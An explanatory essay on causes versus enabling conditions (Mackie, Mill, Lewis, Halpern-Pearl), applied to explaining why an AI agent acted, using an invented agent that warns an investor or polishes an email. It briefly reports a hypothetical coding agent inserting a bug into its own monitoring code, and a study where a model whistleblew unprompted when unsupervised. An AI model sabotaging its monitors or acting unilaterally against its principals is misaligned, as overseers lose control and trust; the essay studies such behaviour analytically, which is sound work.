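# Causes and Enabling Conditions in Explaining Why an AI System Acted as It Did

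## What is being asked when we ask why a system acted

Many things have to be in place for an event to happen, and a causal explanation picks out the one or two that brought it about. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a spark, but an investigator explaining a warehouse fire will name the spark and would think it odd to blame the oxygen. The oxygen is an *enabling condition*, a factor that had to be present for the outcome but that we would not call its cause. Philosophers disagree about whether causes and enabling conditions really differ or whether the distinction only reflects what people find worth mentioning.

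The same dispute arises for AI systems. A language model has thousands of working parts, and nobody chose what most of them do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so no design document gives the reason for an action. Even if researchers listed every part that had to work for a model to take some action, they might still not know why it took that action rather than another, just as a full list of what a fire needs does not explain why the warehouse burned on Tuesday.

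Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, imagine a laboratory that catches its coding agent, a model that writes software on its own, putting a bug into the code that monitors the agent. The agent may have been scheming or merely confused, and each would call for a different repair. Its ability to write code and its access to the file were required in both cases, so a laboratory that could cite only those two facts would not know what to fix.

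### The vocabulary of causes

A *necessary condition* is one without which the outcome does not occur, and a *sufficient condition* is one that guarantees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the examples that using the key is necessary for opening a locked door without force, and being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk. On the textbook account, if one thing is necessary for another, the second is sufficient for the first. So if opening the door requires the key, an open door is sufficient for concluding that somebody used the key, even though the opening did not cause the key to be used. The encyclopedia therefore distinguishes a reason *why* something happened from a reason for *thinking that* it happened. "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar" may be true because Lambert enlivens every seminar he attends, or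 because he can tell in advance which ones will be good. His presence explains the quality of the seminar only in the first case.

*Counterfactual dependence*, also called the but-for test, comes closer to what people mean by a cause. An outcome depends counterfactually on a factor if it would not have occurred without that factor. The match would not have lit if nobody had struck it, so the lighting depends on the striking. Striking is not necessary for lighting matches in general, since a candle flame would also work, but there was no candle on this occasion. The philosopher David Lewis built the best-known theory of causation on this idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis's test keeps the past as it was up to the moment of the change. We imagine the match unstruck and everything earlier the same, without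 asking what would have kept the person from striking it. Lewis later gave a version for chance events, in which an outcome depends on a factor if the outcome would have been much less likely without it.

An *actual cause* is what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, as in "the drought caused the famine." A general cause is what causes outcomes of a given kind, as in "drowsy driving causes crashes." Something can be an actual cause without being a general one. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives the example of a golfer whose ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not in general cause holes-in-one. Measurements of how often a model misbehaves support general claims, whereas people investigating a single incident are looking for an actual cause.

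Many why-questions also involve a *contrast*, the alternative in "why this rather than that?" Adam's hunger explains why he ate the apple rather than tossing it aside, but not why he ate the apple rather than the pear. Philosophers disagree about whether the contrast is part of causation itself. Jonathan Schaffer holds that it is, so a full causal claim has the four-place form "this cause rather than that one brought about this effect rather than that one." Others hold that the contrast only determines which of the many causes makes a good answer.

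A *structural model* makes all this computable. It is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others, and it has its modern form from a book that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2000. The usual example has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle, with Suzy's rock arriving first. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

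- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

To find out what would have happened had Suzy's rock missed, we replace the first equation with one that sets "Suzy's rock hits" to 0, then solve the other equations unchanged. This is called an *intervention*. Billy's rock then hits, and the bottle shatters anyway. The example also shows a weakness in the but-for test, because the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw, but nearly everyone would say that her throw caused it.

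### Parts of a network, and what researchers do to them

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. Its smallest working parts are neurons, each of which produces a single number. Most language models are transformers, which stack many layers. Each layer combines a block of neurons with a set of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, that a part produces on a particular input. Nothing in the network labels what each part does. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, point out that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers.

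*Ablation* means removing or neutralising part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. Researchers replace the part's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value from another input, then run the network again. If a model names capital cities correctly until they ablate one attention head, and then gets them wrong, its answers depended on that head. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes, however, that results can vary with the replacement value.

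*Activation patching* replaces a part's activation on one input with the activation the same part has on a contrasting input. It takes three runs of the network. Researchers run it on a "clean" input and store the activations, then do the same with a "corrupted" input that differs in the respect they care about. The third run repeats the clean one, except that a single part receives its value from the corrupted run. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) treats this swap as an intervention in Pearl's sense, with the network itself as the structural model. Mueller and colleagues write the quantity that such experiments measure, the *indirect effect*, as

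$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is the part under study, $z_1$ is its natural activation, $z_2$ is the substitute, and $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a given word. The formula quantifies the but-for test by measuring how much $m$ changes when $z_2$ replaces $z_1$.

Testing every part in this way is slow because each part needs its own run. *Attribution* gives each input or internal part a score for how much it contributed to an output, measured against a baseline. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, which multiplies the difference between a part's clean and corrupted activations by the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation. If the activations differ by 2 and the measure rises by 0.5 for each unit, the score is 1. One forward pass and one backward pass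 through the network yield scores for all the connections. These scores are estimates, made without changing anything in the network and observing the result, so Mueller and colleagues decline to call gradient-based scores causal.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Researchers usually practise on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Early work defined circuits as connections between features, the concepts that a network represents. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces how later researchers extended the term to connections between whole parts such as attention heads. To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. This is closer to a test of sufficiency, whereas ablating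 a single part tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

### An invented agent

An agent simple enough to describe in one line makes the problem exact. The agent is invented, and no real model follows so tidy a rule. Its task is to improve an email that asks an investor for money, and it can read the company's files. It either warns the investor (W) or complies silently (C), which means that it polishes the email and leaves the investor uninformed. Four factors settle which:

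- S: a part without which the agent produces no output at all is working.
- H: the file shows harm.
- U: nobody is supervising.
- R: somebody has directly asked the agent to warn.

The rule is:

$$W \text{ if and only if } S \text{ and } ((H \text{ and } U) \text{ or } R)$$

If S holds and the condition for W fails, the agent complies silently. If S fails, it does neither. On this occasion S, H and U hold and R does not, so the agent warns the investor. Why did it give the warning?

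The rule is a structural model with one equation for each action, so anyone can run the but-for test by changing one factor at a time.

| Change | S | H | U | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes | no | warns (W) |
| Take away S | no | yes | yes | no | no output |
| Take away H | yes | no | yes | no | complies silently (C) |
| Take away U | yes | yes | no | no | complies silently (C) |

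If any one of S, H and U had been missing, there would have been no warning, so the but-for test cannot single out one of them as the cause. A sufficiency test cannot either, because no factor guarantees a warning by itself, though the three together do. S is necessary for every warning, but H and U are not, because a direct request could replace them. J. L. Mackie's account of causes as "INUS conditions", needed parts of a sufficient set, starts from patterns like this.

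A small change to the case makes the test look worse. Suppose somebody had also asked for a warning, so that R held along with the rest. Without H, the request would still produce the warning, and without R, the harm and the lack of supervision would still produce it. The warning now depends only on S, so the test singles out the one factor that nobody would mention.

S is such a poor answer because silent compliance requires it too. If the file had been harmless, with S and U in place and no request, the agent would have complied silently, and that too would have depended on S. The four factors can combine in sixteen ways. In the eight combinations without S, there is no output. Of the eight with S, five lead to a warning and three to silent compliance. Someone who learns that S held therefore knows that the agent did something, but not whether it gave a warning or complied silently. This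 seems a good reason to set S apart from H and U, but a philosopher who holds that causes are whatever an outcome depends on would still count S as a cause, because the warning would not have happened without it.

H and U are harder to tell apart, because they play the same role in the rule and exchanging them would not change any result. People who study real models nonetheless treat such factors differently. Aditya and Gerson ran a test much like the invented one, in which the language model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email and came across a file showing that the company's main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model blew the whistle in about 65% of runs. Among the possible reasons, they classed ethical concern as a "motivating factor" and the absence of human oversight as an "enabling factor", one that affects whether the model acts on a motive it already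 has. This distinction may well be right, but nothing in the invented agent's rule supports it. If H is the cause and U only an enabling condition, the difference must come from something other than the pattern of dependence, such as what is normal in such a situation or what the agent was aiming at. The views on causes and enabling conditions disagree about what, if anything, separates S, H and U.

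## Mackie's account: a needed part of a sufficient set, within a field

Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) starts from a house fire that experts conclude was caused by an electrical short-circuit. They call the short-circuit the cause even though they know it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the fire. An overturned oil stove would also have set the house alight, and the short-circuit would not have done so if nothing inflammable had been nearby or if there had been a good sprinkler overhead.

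Mackie answers that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together guaranteed the fire. The set also included the inflammable material, the absence of a sprinkler and no doubt many other things. This set was not necessary, since the fire could have started in another way, but its other members would not have produced a fire without the short-circuit. Mackie calls a factor like the short-circuit an *INUS condition*, which stands for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set of conditions.

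### The formula and the four claims

Write $A$ for the short-circuit, $B$ for the inflammable material and $N$ for the absence of a sprinkler, and suppose that these three are enough. Then $ABN$ is a *minimal sufficient condition*. It guarantees the fire, and it would stop doing so if we dropped any member. Fires that start from an oil stove have a set of their own, and so do fires that an arsonist lights. Mackie assumes that the fire has some necessary and sufficient condition, in which case the whole list of such sets, joined by "or", is one. Let $X$ stand for the other members of $A$'s set and $Y$ for the other sets on the list. $A$ counts as an INUS condition of the result $P$ exactly when we can find an $X$ and a $Y$ such that

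$$(AX \text{ or } Y) \text{ is necessary and sufficient for } P$$

while neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient for $P$ alone.

Sometimes $X$ or $Y$ is missing. If $A$ guarantees $P$ without help, the formula shrinks to ($A$ or $Y$). If $A$'s set is the only one on the list, it shrinks to $AX$, and if both things are true, to $A$. Mackie calls a factor that fits any of the four forms *at least an INUS condition*. Somebody who says "$A$ caused $P$" is then often making four claims without spelling them out:

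1. $A$ is at least an INUS condition of $P$.
2. $A$ was present on this occasion.
3. The other members of its set, $X$, were present too.
4. Every sufficient set that lacks $A$ was incomplete.

Anyone disputing the experts' finding has to challenge one of these claims, for instance by showing that somebody had also knocked over a lit stove. Mackie considers the claims an important part of what "caused" means, but doesn't say they are all of it.

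We can make these claims without knowing what $X$ and $Y$ are. If blue litmus paper turns red when we dip it in a liquid, and nothing else relevant changed at that moment, the dipping was at least an INUS condition of the change. Mackie calls what we learn this way a "gappy" law. A laboratory could run the invented agent twice, once with a harmful file and once with a harmless one, and learn in the same way that H is at least an INUS condition of a warning. It could learn this without having seen the rule, and it would still not know what U or R did.

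The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that Mackie confuses events with descriptions of events, and applies logical operations such as "or" and "not" to things they do not fit. *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004), a philosophy course handout, reports that Kim suggested keeping the analysis for claims about kinds of events. The example of the invented agent avoids this problem because its letters stand for kinds of circumstance, which either hold or do not hold on a given run.

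Multiplying out the agent's rule puts it into Mackie's form:

$$W \text{ if and only if } SHU \text{ or } SR$$

For H, the rest of the set is S and U, and the other set is SR. Neither H alone nor S and U without H would guarantee a warning. S, H and U all held, and SR was incomplete because nobody had asked for a warning. So all four claims hold, and the harm in the file caused the warning. But the same reasoning also makes U and S causes. S belongs to both sets, but Mackie's definition allows an INUS condition to appear in every set on the list. In the house fire, the inflammable material also meets all four claims, as the short-circuit does.

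Mackie accepts this. He writes that every member of the set has an equal right to be called a cause, and that ranking them as main and secondary is arbitrary. One of his remarks about ordinary speech would even lead us to pick the wrong factor. He says we call a virus *the* cause of yellow fever, but say only that eating sweets causes tooth decay, because the virus belongs to every set that produces yellow fever, whereas teeth can decay without sweets. S merely keeps the agent running, but it belongs to every set that produces a warning. By that usage, S would be *the* cause of the agent's warnings, and the harm in the file would be only one of the things that cause them.

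### The causal field

Mackie distinguishes causes from conditions using the *causal field*, an idea he took from the philosopher John Anderson. A field is the range of cases within which we look for a cause. The effect occurs in only some of these cases, and the cause must distinguish them from the rest, so anything present throughout the field cannot be the cause.

"What causes influenza?" may be a question about human beings in general, in which case the virus can be part of the answer. It may also be a question about people who have all been exposed to the virus, only some of whom fall ill, and then the answer must be something else. The question of what caused a man's skin cancer can also be read in two ways. If we want to know why he has it now and did not have it before, the field is his life so far, and a dose of radiation can be the cause. If we want to know why he has it when other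 men who received the same radiation do not, the field is the men who received that radiation, so the cause must be some difference between him and the others, perhaps one in his constitution that nobody has identified.

The cancer example comes from Michael Scriven, who discussed it in terms of a *contrast class*, meaning the cases without the effect that we compare with the case that has it. Mackie defines his field as the contrast class plus the case we want to explain. In the second cancer question, the contrast class is the other irradiated men, and the field is those men plus the patient.

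Once the field is specified, the first of the four claims becomes that $A$ is at least an INUS condition of $P$ *in the field F*. This also answers the old objection that no short list of conditions is strictly sufficient for a fire, because a nuclear explosion might destroy the earth just after the short-circuit. Mackie replies that such an explosion would fall outside the field, so we need not list its absence among the conditions.

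The inflammable material cannot be a cause if the field is this house with all its lasting features, including what lay near the wiring, because the material is then part of the field. It can be a cause if we describe the house more loosely. Mackie calls this choice "in general an arbitrary matter", and insists only that nobody treat the same feature as both part of the field and a possible cause.

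The table shows how the choice of field changes the answer for the invented agent in the run where S, H and U held and R did not.

| Field | What settles a warning within it | What can be the cause |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | SHU or SR | S, H or U |
| Runs that produce output | HU or R | H or U |
| Unsupervised runs that produce output | H or R | H |
| Runs on harmful files that produce output | U or R | U |
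| Unsupervised runs on harmful files | S | S |

Asking why the agent warned the investor *rather than complying silently* makes silent compliance the contrast class. Silent compliance also needs S, so S holds throughout the field and doesn't count as a cause. But the question doesn't separate H from U, because the agent complies silently when there is no harm, when somebody is watching, or both. To exclude U as well, we have to compare the run only with other unsupervised runs. A security engineer who compared it with supervised runs on the same file would name the lack of supervision instead, and would be just as correct.

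Even S can count as the cause in a different field. Suppose the agent had crashed on this same file every night for a week, always unsupervised, until a technician repaired the broken part. The technician would explain tonight's warning by the repair, and in the field of those runs, S is the only thing that makes a difference.

I would say, then, that the field restates the problem more than it solves it.

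Mackie's account replaces the question "is this a cause or a condition?" with "compared with which cases?" Once someone has chosen the comparison, the formula determines which factors count as causes and which as conditions, but the account gives no rule for choosing it. Scriven reached much the same conclusion in a 1966 essay, reprinted in Sosa and Tooley's anthology *Causation* (1993). He wrote that when an effect needs two factors, neither is *the* cause until the context turns the other into a standing condition. The same choice comes up in attribution, where a score depends on the baseline the researcher picks.

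The lecture notes *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* also object that the account admits too many causes. A frayed wire starts a fire only if nobody disconnects it, so every adult's failure to disconnect it counts as a cause. A narrower field could exclude people who were nowhere near the wire, but it would still admit many causes that nobody would accept. The notes add that the formula does not distinguish a thing that acts from a thing acted upon. When a pot of water boils over a gas flame, the formula makes the presence of the water as much a cause of the boiling as the flame is.

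### Two bullets and a backup

Two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment. Each belongs to a set that guarantees his death, but the fourth claim fails for both, because the other bullet's set is also complete. Mackie accepts that neither bullet counts as the cause and observes that we would hesitate to call either one the cause. In *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), he held that the two bullets together caused the death.

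Mackie reaches a different answer in the case of a cricket match. A wicket-keeper, the fielder who stands behind the batsman, is injured. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops a catch that he would have taken. Either misfortune would have been enough to lose the match, so each belongs to a separate sufficient set. The injury belongs to both sets, and Mackie therefore says it caused the defeat. He calls a factor *necessary post factum*, or necessary after the fact, if it belongs to every sufficient set whose conditions were all present on the occasion.

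This creates a problem for the invented agent when somebody has also asked for a warning, because SHU and SR are then both complete. H and U belong only to the first set and R only to the second, while S belongs to both, as the injury did. On Mackie's account, S alone is therefore the cause, as it was on the but-for test. If we narrow the field to runs that produce output, S is excluded and no single factor is left as the cause. A laboratory could not use the account to find out whether the agent had acted on the harm or on the request.

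One reply is to give up the fourth claim. Lawyers use Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result. On this test, each bullet caused the death, and H, U and R all caused the warning. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead handle such cases by testing whether the result depends on a condition while holding other variables at chosen values.

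Backup causes raise a related problem. Suppose Smith and Jones commit a crime, but their boss would have sent others to do it if they had not. The crime does not depend on their action, $A$. In 1965, Mackie nonetheless counted $A$ as its cause, because $A$ belongs to a complete set, $AX$. The rival set, which combines their *not* acting with the boss's readiness to send others, $Z$, was incomplete because they did act.

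This argument has a gap, because $X$ and $Z$ were both present and together they guarantee the crime whatever Smith and Jones do. If the pair act, $X$ is enough to complete the crime, and if they do not, $Z$ is. So $XZ$ is another minimal sufficient set that was complete and lacks $A$, which means the fourth claim, read strictly, is false.

By 1974 Mackie had changed his verdict. According to *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007), Mackie denied that the pair's act caused the crime and called it only a "producing cause", one that affected exactly how the event came about. Strevens objects that it is too easy to be a producing cause. A bystander's gravity slightly alters how a poisoned man dies, so it too is a producing cause of his death.

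Strevens thinks Mackie had no need to retreat. On Strevens's reading, a cause has to be a needed member of at least one sufficient set whose members are all true. Suppose a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball while his grandmother stands by, ready to throw hers if he fails. His throw, the clear path of the ball and the position of the jar guarantee the breakage, and the throw is needed in that set. His throw therefore counts as a cause, even though it would be redundant in a larger set that included his grandmother's readiness to throw. Her readiness does not count as a cause, because a set in which her ball hits the jar would have to include something false. The same reasoning gives the right answer for Suzy and Billy, because Billy's rock could shatter the bottle only if the bottle were still standing when the rock arrived, and it was not.

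### Two effects of one cause

At five o'clock the factory hooters sound in Manchester, and a moment later workers in London go home. The hooters do not send the Londoners home, but Mackie showed in 1974 that his own formula says they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) sets out the structure. Let $T$ be its being five o'clock, $M$ the sounding of the Manchester hooters and $L$ the Londoners' leaving:

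$$M \text{ if and only if } (T \text{ and } J) \text{ or } D$$

$$L \text{ if and only if } (T \text{ and } K) \text{ or } E$$

$J$ and $K$ are the other conditions needed in each city, and $D$ and $E$ are whatever else would produce each effect. If the hooters sound and $D$ is absent, it must be five o'clock. If $K$ also holds, the Londoners leave. So $M$, $K$ and the absence of $D$ form a sufficient set for $L$, and $M$ is a needed member of it.

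An agent that keeps a log can produce the same pattern. Suppose that whenever S and H hold, the invented agent also writes "harm found" in a file that nothing reads. The entry and U together guarantee a warning, and neither does so alone, so the entry is an INUS condition of the warning. Someone who only tabulated past runs that produced output could not tell the entry from H, because the two would always occur together. Blocking the entry and seeing the warning go out anyway would show that the entry does not cause it.

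To fix this, Mackie added a requirement of *causal priority*. As a first approximation, one event is causally prior to another if somebody could have prevented the second by preventing the first. Silencing the Manchester hooters would not have kept anyone at work in London. The requirement was also needed to distinguish causes from effects, which the formula does not do. Mackie had already noted in 1965 that if $A$ is at least an INUS condition of $P$, then $P$ is normally at least an INUS condition of $A$. His final version defined priority by whether one event was already fixed while the other was still open. Mackie admitted that this cannot work if everything is fixed in advance, and he did not claim that the analysis succeeded.

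Strevens proposes a different repair, which also deals with a purely logical trick. Suppose a set of facts guarantees a sultan's death and includes the fact that the vizier poisoned his wine. The trick is to replace that fact with two others: that a courtier sneezed, and that either the courtier did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine. The new set still guarantees the death, but would not without the sneeze, so the sneeze is an INUS condition of the death. Sosa and Tooley use the same construction against the broader view that a cause is whatever is sufficient in the circumstances.

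Strevens answers that a set must be *causally* sufficient. Every step in the reasoning from the conditions to the effect has to follow a real causal influence, of the kind physical laws describe. No sound travels from the Manchester hooters to the London workers, and no physical process corresponds to "either he did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine". This repair takes causal influence for granted, whereas Mackie had hoped to explain causation through regularities, and Strevens says that Mackie would have rejected it. This seems to be less of a problem for a neural network, where known arithmetic links each activation to earlier ones and researchers can see which parts are able to influence which.

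### Mackie's later view and recent regularity theories

In *The Cement of the Universe*, Mackie also separated our idea of a cause from causation as it exists in the world. He argued that we think of a cause as something necessary in the circumstances for its effect and causally prior to it. He now used INUS conditions to describe the regularities in the world that justify applying that idea.

Ennis, in *Mackie's Singular Causality and Linked Overdetermination*, challenges the claim that we call something a cause only when we think it was necessary in the circumstances. Scriven had already described a difficult case for this claim, in which radicals attempt a coup while the army watches, ready to bring down the government if they fail. If the coup succeeds, it causes the government's fall, though the government would have fallen without it.

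Being necessary in the circumstances means passing the but-for test, and S, H and U all pass it. Mackie used the field to set some conditions aside. He held that the rest are causes, even though we leave them out of an explanation for practical reasons.

Other philosophers have tried to keep the regularities without a separate notion of priority. Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May proposed in 2001 that the list of sufficient sets must contain nothing redundant. In the hooters case, we can strike out the set containing the Manchester hooters, because whenever it is complete, the set containing five o'clock is complete too. We cannot strike out the five o'clock set, because the Londoners still leave on days when the Manchester hooters are broken. The method works only if each effect has at least two possible causes. In the agent case as described, it would not remove the log entry, because only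 S and H together can produce one. It would remove the entry if somebody could also type it by hand.

Michael Baumgartner added that a cause must stay non-redundant however many further factors we add to the analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory handles both overdetermination and backup causes. But Holger Andreas and Mario Günther argued in 2024 that his theory, like their own regularity theory, can either explain causation in non-causal terms or apply to the standard test cases, but not both.

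These refinements exclude false causes such as the hooters, but they don't exclude S, H or U. Neither set in "SHU or SR" is redundant, nor is any member of either set. S, H and U would therefore all count as causes of the warning, unless some further factor made one of them redundant.

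## The view that every factor the outcome depends on is equally a cause

Mackie's formula makes S, H and U all causes of the agent's warning, and some philosophers accept this result. They hold that everything an outcome depended on is equally a cause of it. On their view, calling one factor "the cause" and the others "conditions" reflects the speaker's interests, not a difference in how the outcome came about.

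### Mill and Lewis

John Stuart Mill gave an early version of the view in *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843). In his example, someone eats a dish and dies, and people say that eating it caused the death. But the dish would kill only a person with a particular constitution and state of health, and perhaps only in certain weather. Mill concludes that the real cause is the eating and these conditions together, and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them" and withhold it from the rest.

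Mill also explains why one condition tends to stand out. When someone dies after eating a particular dish, the eating is an event, whereas the person's constitution is a state that may have lasted for decades. Because the event is the last condition to be met and the death follows it, the two look more closely connected than they are. But people do not always name the last condition. When a stone sinks in water, we can say that it sinks because of the earth's attraction, because it is close enough to the earth, or because it is denser than water. We sometimes name an absence, as when we say that an enemy surprised the army because the sentinel had left his post. Mill thought our capricious choice of which condition to call the cause was the best evidence that the distinction between causes and conditions has no scientific basis.

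Suppose the invented agent had been running unsupervised all evening and sent its warning when it opened the harmful file. Most people would probably name the harm as the cause. Now suppose it had read the file in the afternoon, while a supervisor was watching, and sent the warning as soon as she went home. Most people would then probably name the lack of supervision. In both cases, S, H and U hold when the agent sends the warning, and the agent follows the same rule.

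Mill also said that the distinction between a thing that acts and a thing acted upon is illusory. So he would presumably not have objected to Mackie's formula treating the water in the pot and the flame beneath it alike.

For Mill, strictly speaking, only the whole set of factors is the cause. David Lewis instead counted each factor as a cause. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, quote a passage from his 1973 paper listing causes that people single out, such as those that are abnormal or under human control. Lewis wrote, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." He wanted to know what makes something one of the causes at all.

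*Causal Explanation* (Lewis, 1986) applies this view to explanations. It considers a car crash that depends on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has causes of its own, which are also causes of the crash. The *causal history* of the crash therefore includes the driver's bad upbringing and the birth of his grandmother. If one person says the tyre was the cause and another says it was the drink, they may agree about this history but disagree about which part of it matters most for some purpose, such as finding something to repair or somebody to blame. Lewis admits that it would be strange to call the availability of petrol a cause of the crash, but he does not think it would be false.

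On his account, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. We can do this by naming a cause, but also by saying what the history does not contain. If someone asks why a CIA man was present when a statesman dropped dead, answering "just coincidence" rules out a plot. Even a doctor who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" gives some information, since he rules out the possibility that opium does nothing and merchants secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug.

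### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

The but-for test still fails when a second factor would have been enough by itself to produce the outcome. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008; journal version 2005) discusses two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down before fire B gets there. Many juries would call fire A the actual cause, although the house would have burned without it.

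Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but apply it under a *contingency*, a supposition about the values of other variables. Suppose that firefighters had reached the house after fire A's arrival time but before fire B's. Then the house would have survived if nobody had started fire A, so the burning depends on A. But the burning also depends on fire B, under the contingency that nobody started fire A. They exclude B by allowing only contingencies that do not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. They made this restriction precise in 2001 and tightened it in 2005.

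Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares both versions with a simpler one of his own. All three have the same structure. A factor, or a group of factors taken together, is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The factor and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. Under some permitted contingency, the outcome would not have occurred if the factor had been different.
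3. No smaller part of the factor satisfies the first two clauses.

The third clause removes padding. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette *and sneezing* would count as a cause of a fire.

The versions differ only in the second clause. Let $X$ be the candidate cause, with actual value $x$, and let $F$ be the other variables that the contingency fixes. The clause requires some different value $x'$ and some values $f$ for which

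$$[X \leftarrow x',\ F \leftarrow f] \text{ gives no warning}$$

where each arrow stands for an intervention that sets a variable. In the 2015 definition, $f$ has to consist of the values that the variables in $F$ actually had. We may freeze other factors where they were, but we may not change them.

The 2005 definition allows any values for $f$ but strengthens the safeguard in the 2001 definition. The warning must occur whenever we return $X$ to its actual value, impose all or any part of the contingency, and reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The 2001 definition required this only when the whole contingency was imposed.

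In the agent's original run, with no request, S, H and U are causes under all three definitions. Each passes the but-for test without any contingency, and Halpern proves that any factor that does so is a cause under all three.

Suppose somebody had also asked for a warning, so that H fails the but-for test. Under the 2005 definition, we can still test H by supposing that nobody made the request. The agent then warns if the file shows harm and does not warn otherwise. The safeguard also holds, because S, H and U together produce a warning with or without a request. So H is a cause, and U is a cause for the same reason. R is a cause under the contingency that the file is harmless, and S passes the but-for test, so all four factors are causes.

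The 2015 definition does not let us remove the request (R) when we test H, because the request was actually made. H alone is therefore not a cause. Removing H and R together makes the warning disappear, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so the pair is a cause and H is *part of a cause*. U and R form another such pair. Halpern notes that what we ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause on this definition.

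The 2001 definition can count a factor as a cause even when it contributed nothing to the outcome. Suppose that the file shows harm (H) and somebody has asked for a warning, but a supervisor is watching. The request produces the warning and the harm contributes nothing, since H matters only when the run is unsupervised (U). The 2001 definition still counts H as a cause, because the warning would depend on H if the supervisor were absent and nobody had made the request. The 2005 safeguard prevents this by also testing parts of this contingency. If we remove the request but leave the supervisor in place, there is no warning even with H, so H is not a cause.

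| Factors that held | Pass the but-for test | Causes, 2005 definition | Causes, 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, H, U | S, H, U | S, H, U | S, H, U |
| S, H, U, R | S | S, H, U, R | S; H with R; U with R |
| S, H, R | S, R | S, R | S, R |

When all four factors hold, both of these definitions improve on Mackie's account, which left S as the only cause. They still don't tell a laboratory whether the agent acted on the harm or on the request. A more detailed model can do so. Suppose that the agent looks for a request first and considers the file only if it finds none:

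- The request triggers the warning if S and R hold.
- The harm triggers the warning if S, H and U hold and the request has not triggered it.
- The agent warns if either one triggers the warning.

This agent behaves the same as the original in all sixteen combinations of the four factors. When all four hold, the request triggers the warning and the harm does not. To test R under the 2015 definition, we can freeze "the harm triggers the warning" at its actual value, "no". There is then no warning without the request, so R is a cause on its own. H is neither a cause nor part of one. The 2005 definition gives the same results. This case has the same structure as the Suzy and Billy case, with the request in place of Suzy's rock.

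Someone who knew only the agent's inputs and outputs could not distinguish it from an agent that weighs both reasons at once. They would need to know what happened inside the agent to tell whether the harm was a cause of the warning.

The verdicts also depend on choices made by whoever builds the causal model. Halpern and Pearl call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because disagreement can then focus on which model describes the situation better. If we want to take oxygen and dry wood for granted in a model of a forest fire, we make them *exogenous*, which means the model takes their values as given and only the remaining variables can be causes. Making S exogenous would remove it from every row of the table.

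This is much like choosing Mackie's field, and it means the definitions treat factors equally only if the modeller has not already put them in the background. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) ask what makes a model appropriate. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) adds assumptions about what is normal, because he thinks there must be more to causation than the equations.

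### Whether our habit of selecting causes refutes the view

In experiments, people tend to rate someone who broke a rule as more of a cause than someone who followed it, even when the outcome depended equally on both. Bebb and Beebee ask whether this refutes *egalitarianism*, by which they mean the claim that our ordinary concept of causation treats all causes alike. They describe two ways to defend it.

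One defence of this view is that the people in the experiments are mistaken, perhaps because a wish to blame somebody leads them to exaggerate that person's part in what happened. But identifying the psychological process does not show that it is faulty. Hitchcock and Knobe, like Blanchard and Schaffer, propose that people select causes according to which alternatives come readily to mind. Hitchcock and Knobe regard this as a competent use of the concept of a cause, while Blanchard and Schaffer call it a bias.

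An experiment by Samland and Waldmann gives this defence some support. In its scenario, a gardener has read that two chemicals can kill plants when combined, so he forbids his two assistants, Alex and Benni, to use one of them. Benni uses it anyway, Alex uses the permitted one, and some plants dry up. Participants who read a description of the spraying rated Benni's as more of a cause than Alex's. Other participants, who saw slides in which the plants dried up only when both chemicals were present, rated the two similarly. Bebb and Beebee point out that one group must be wrong whether or not causes are equal, because both groups were judging the same situation. If the finding holds up, opponents of egalitarianism also have to say that many ordinary judgements are mistaken.

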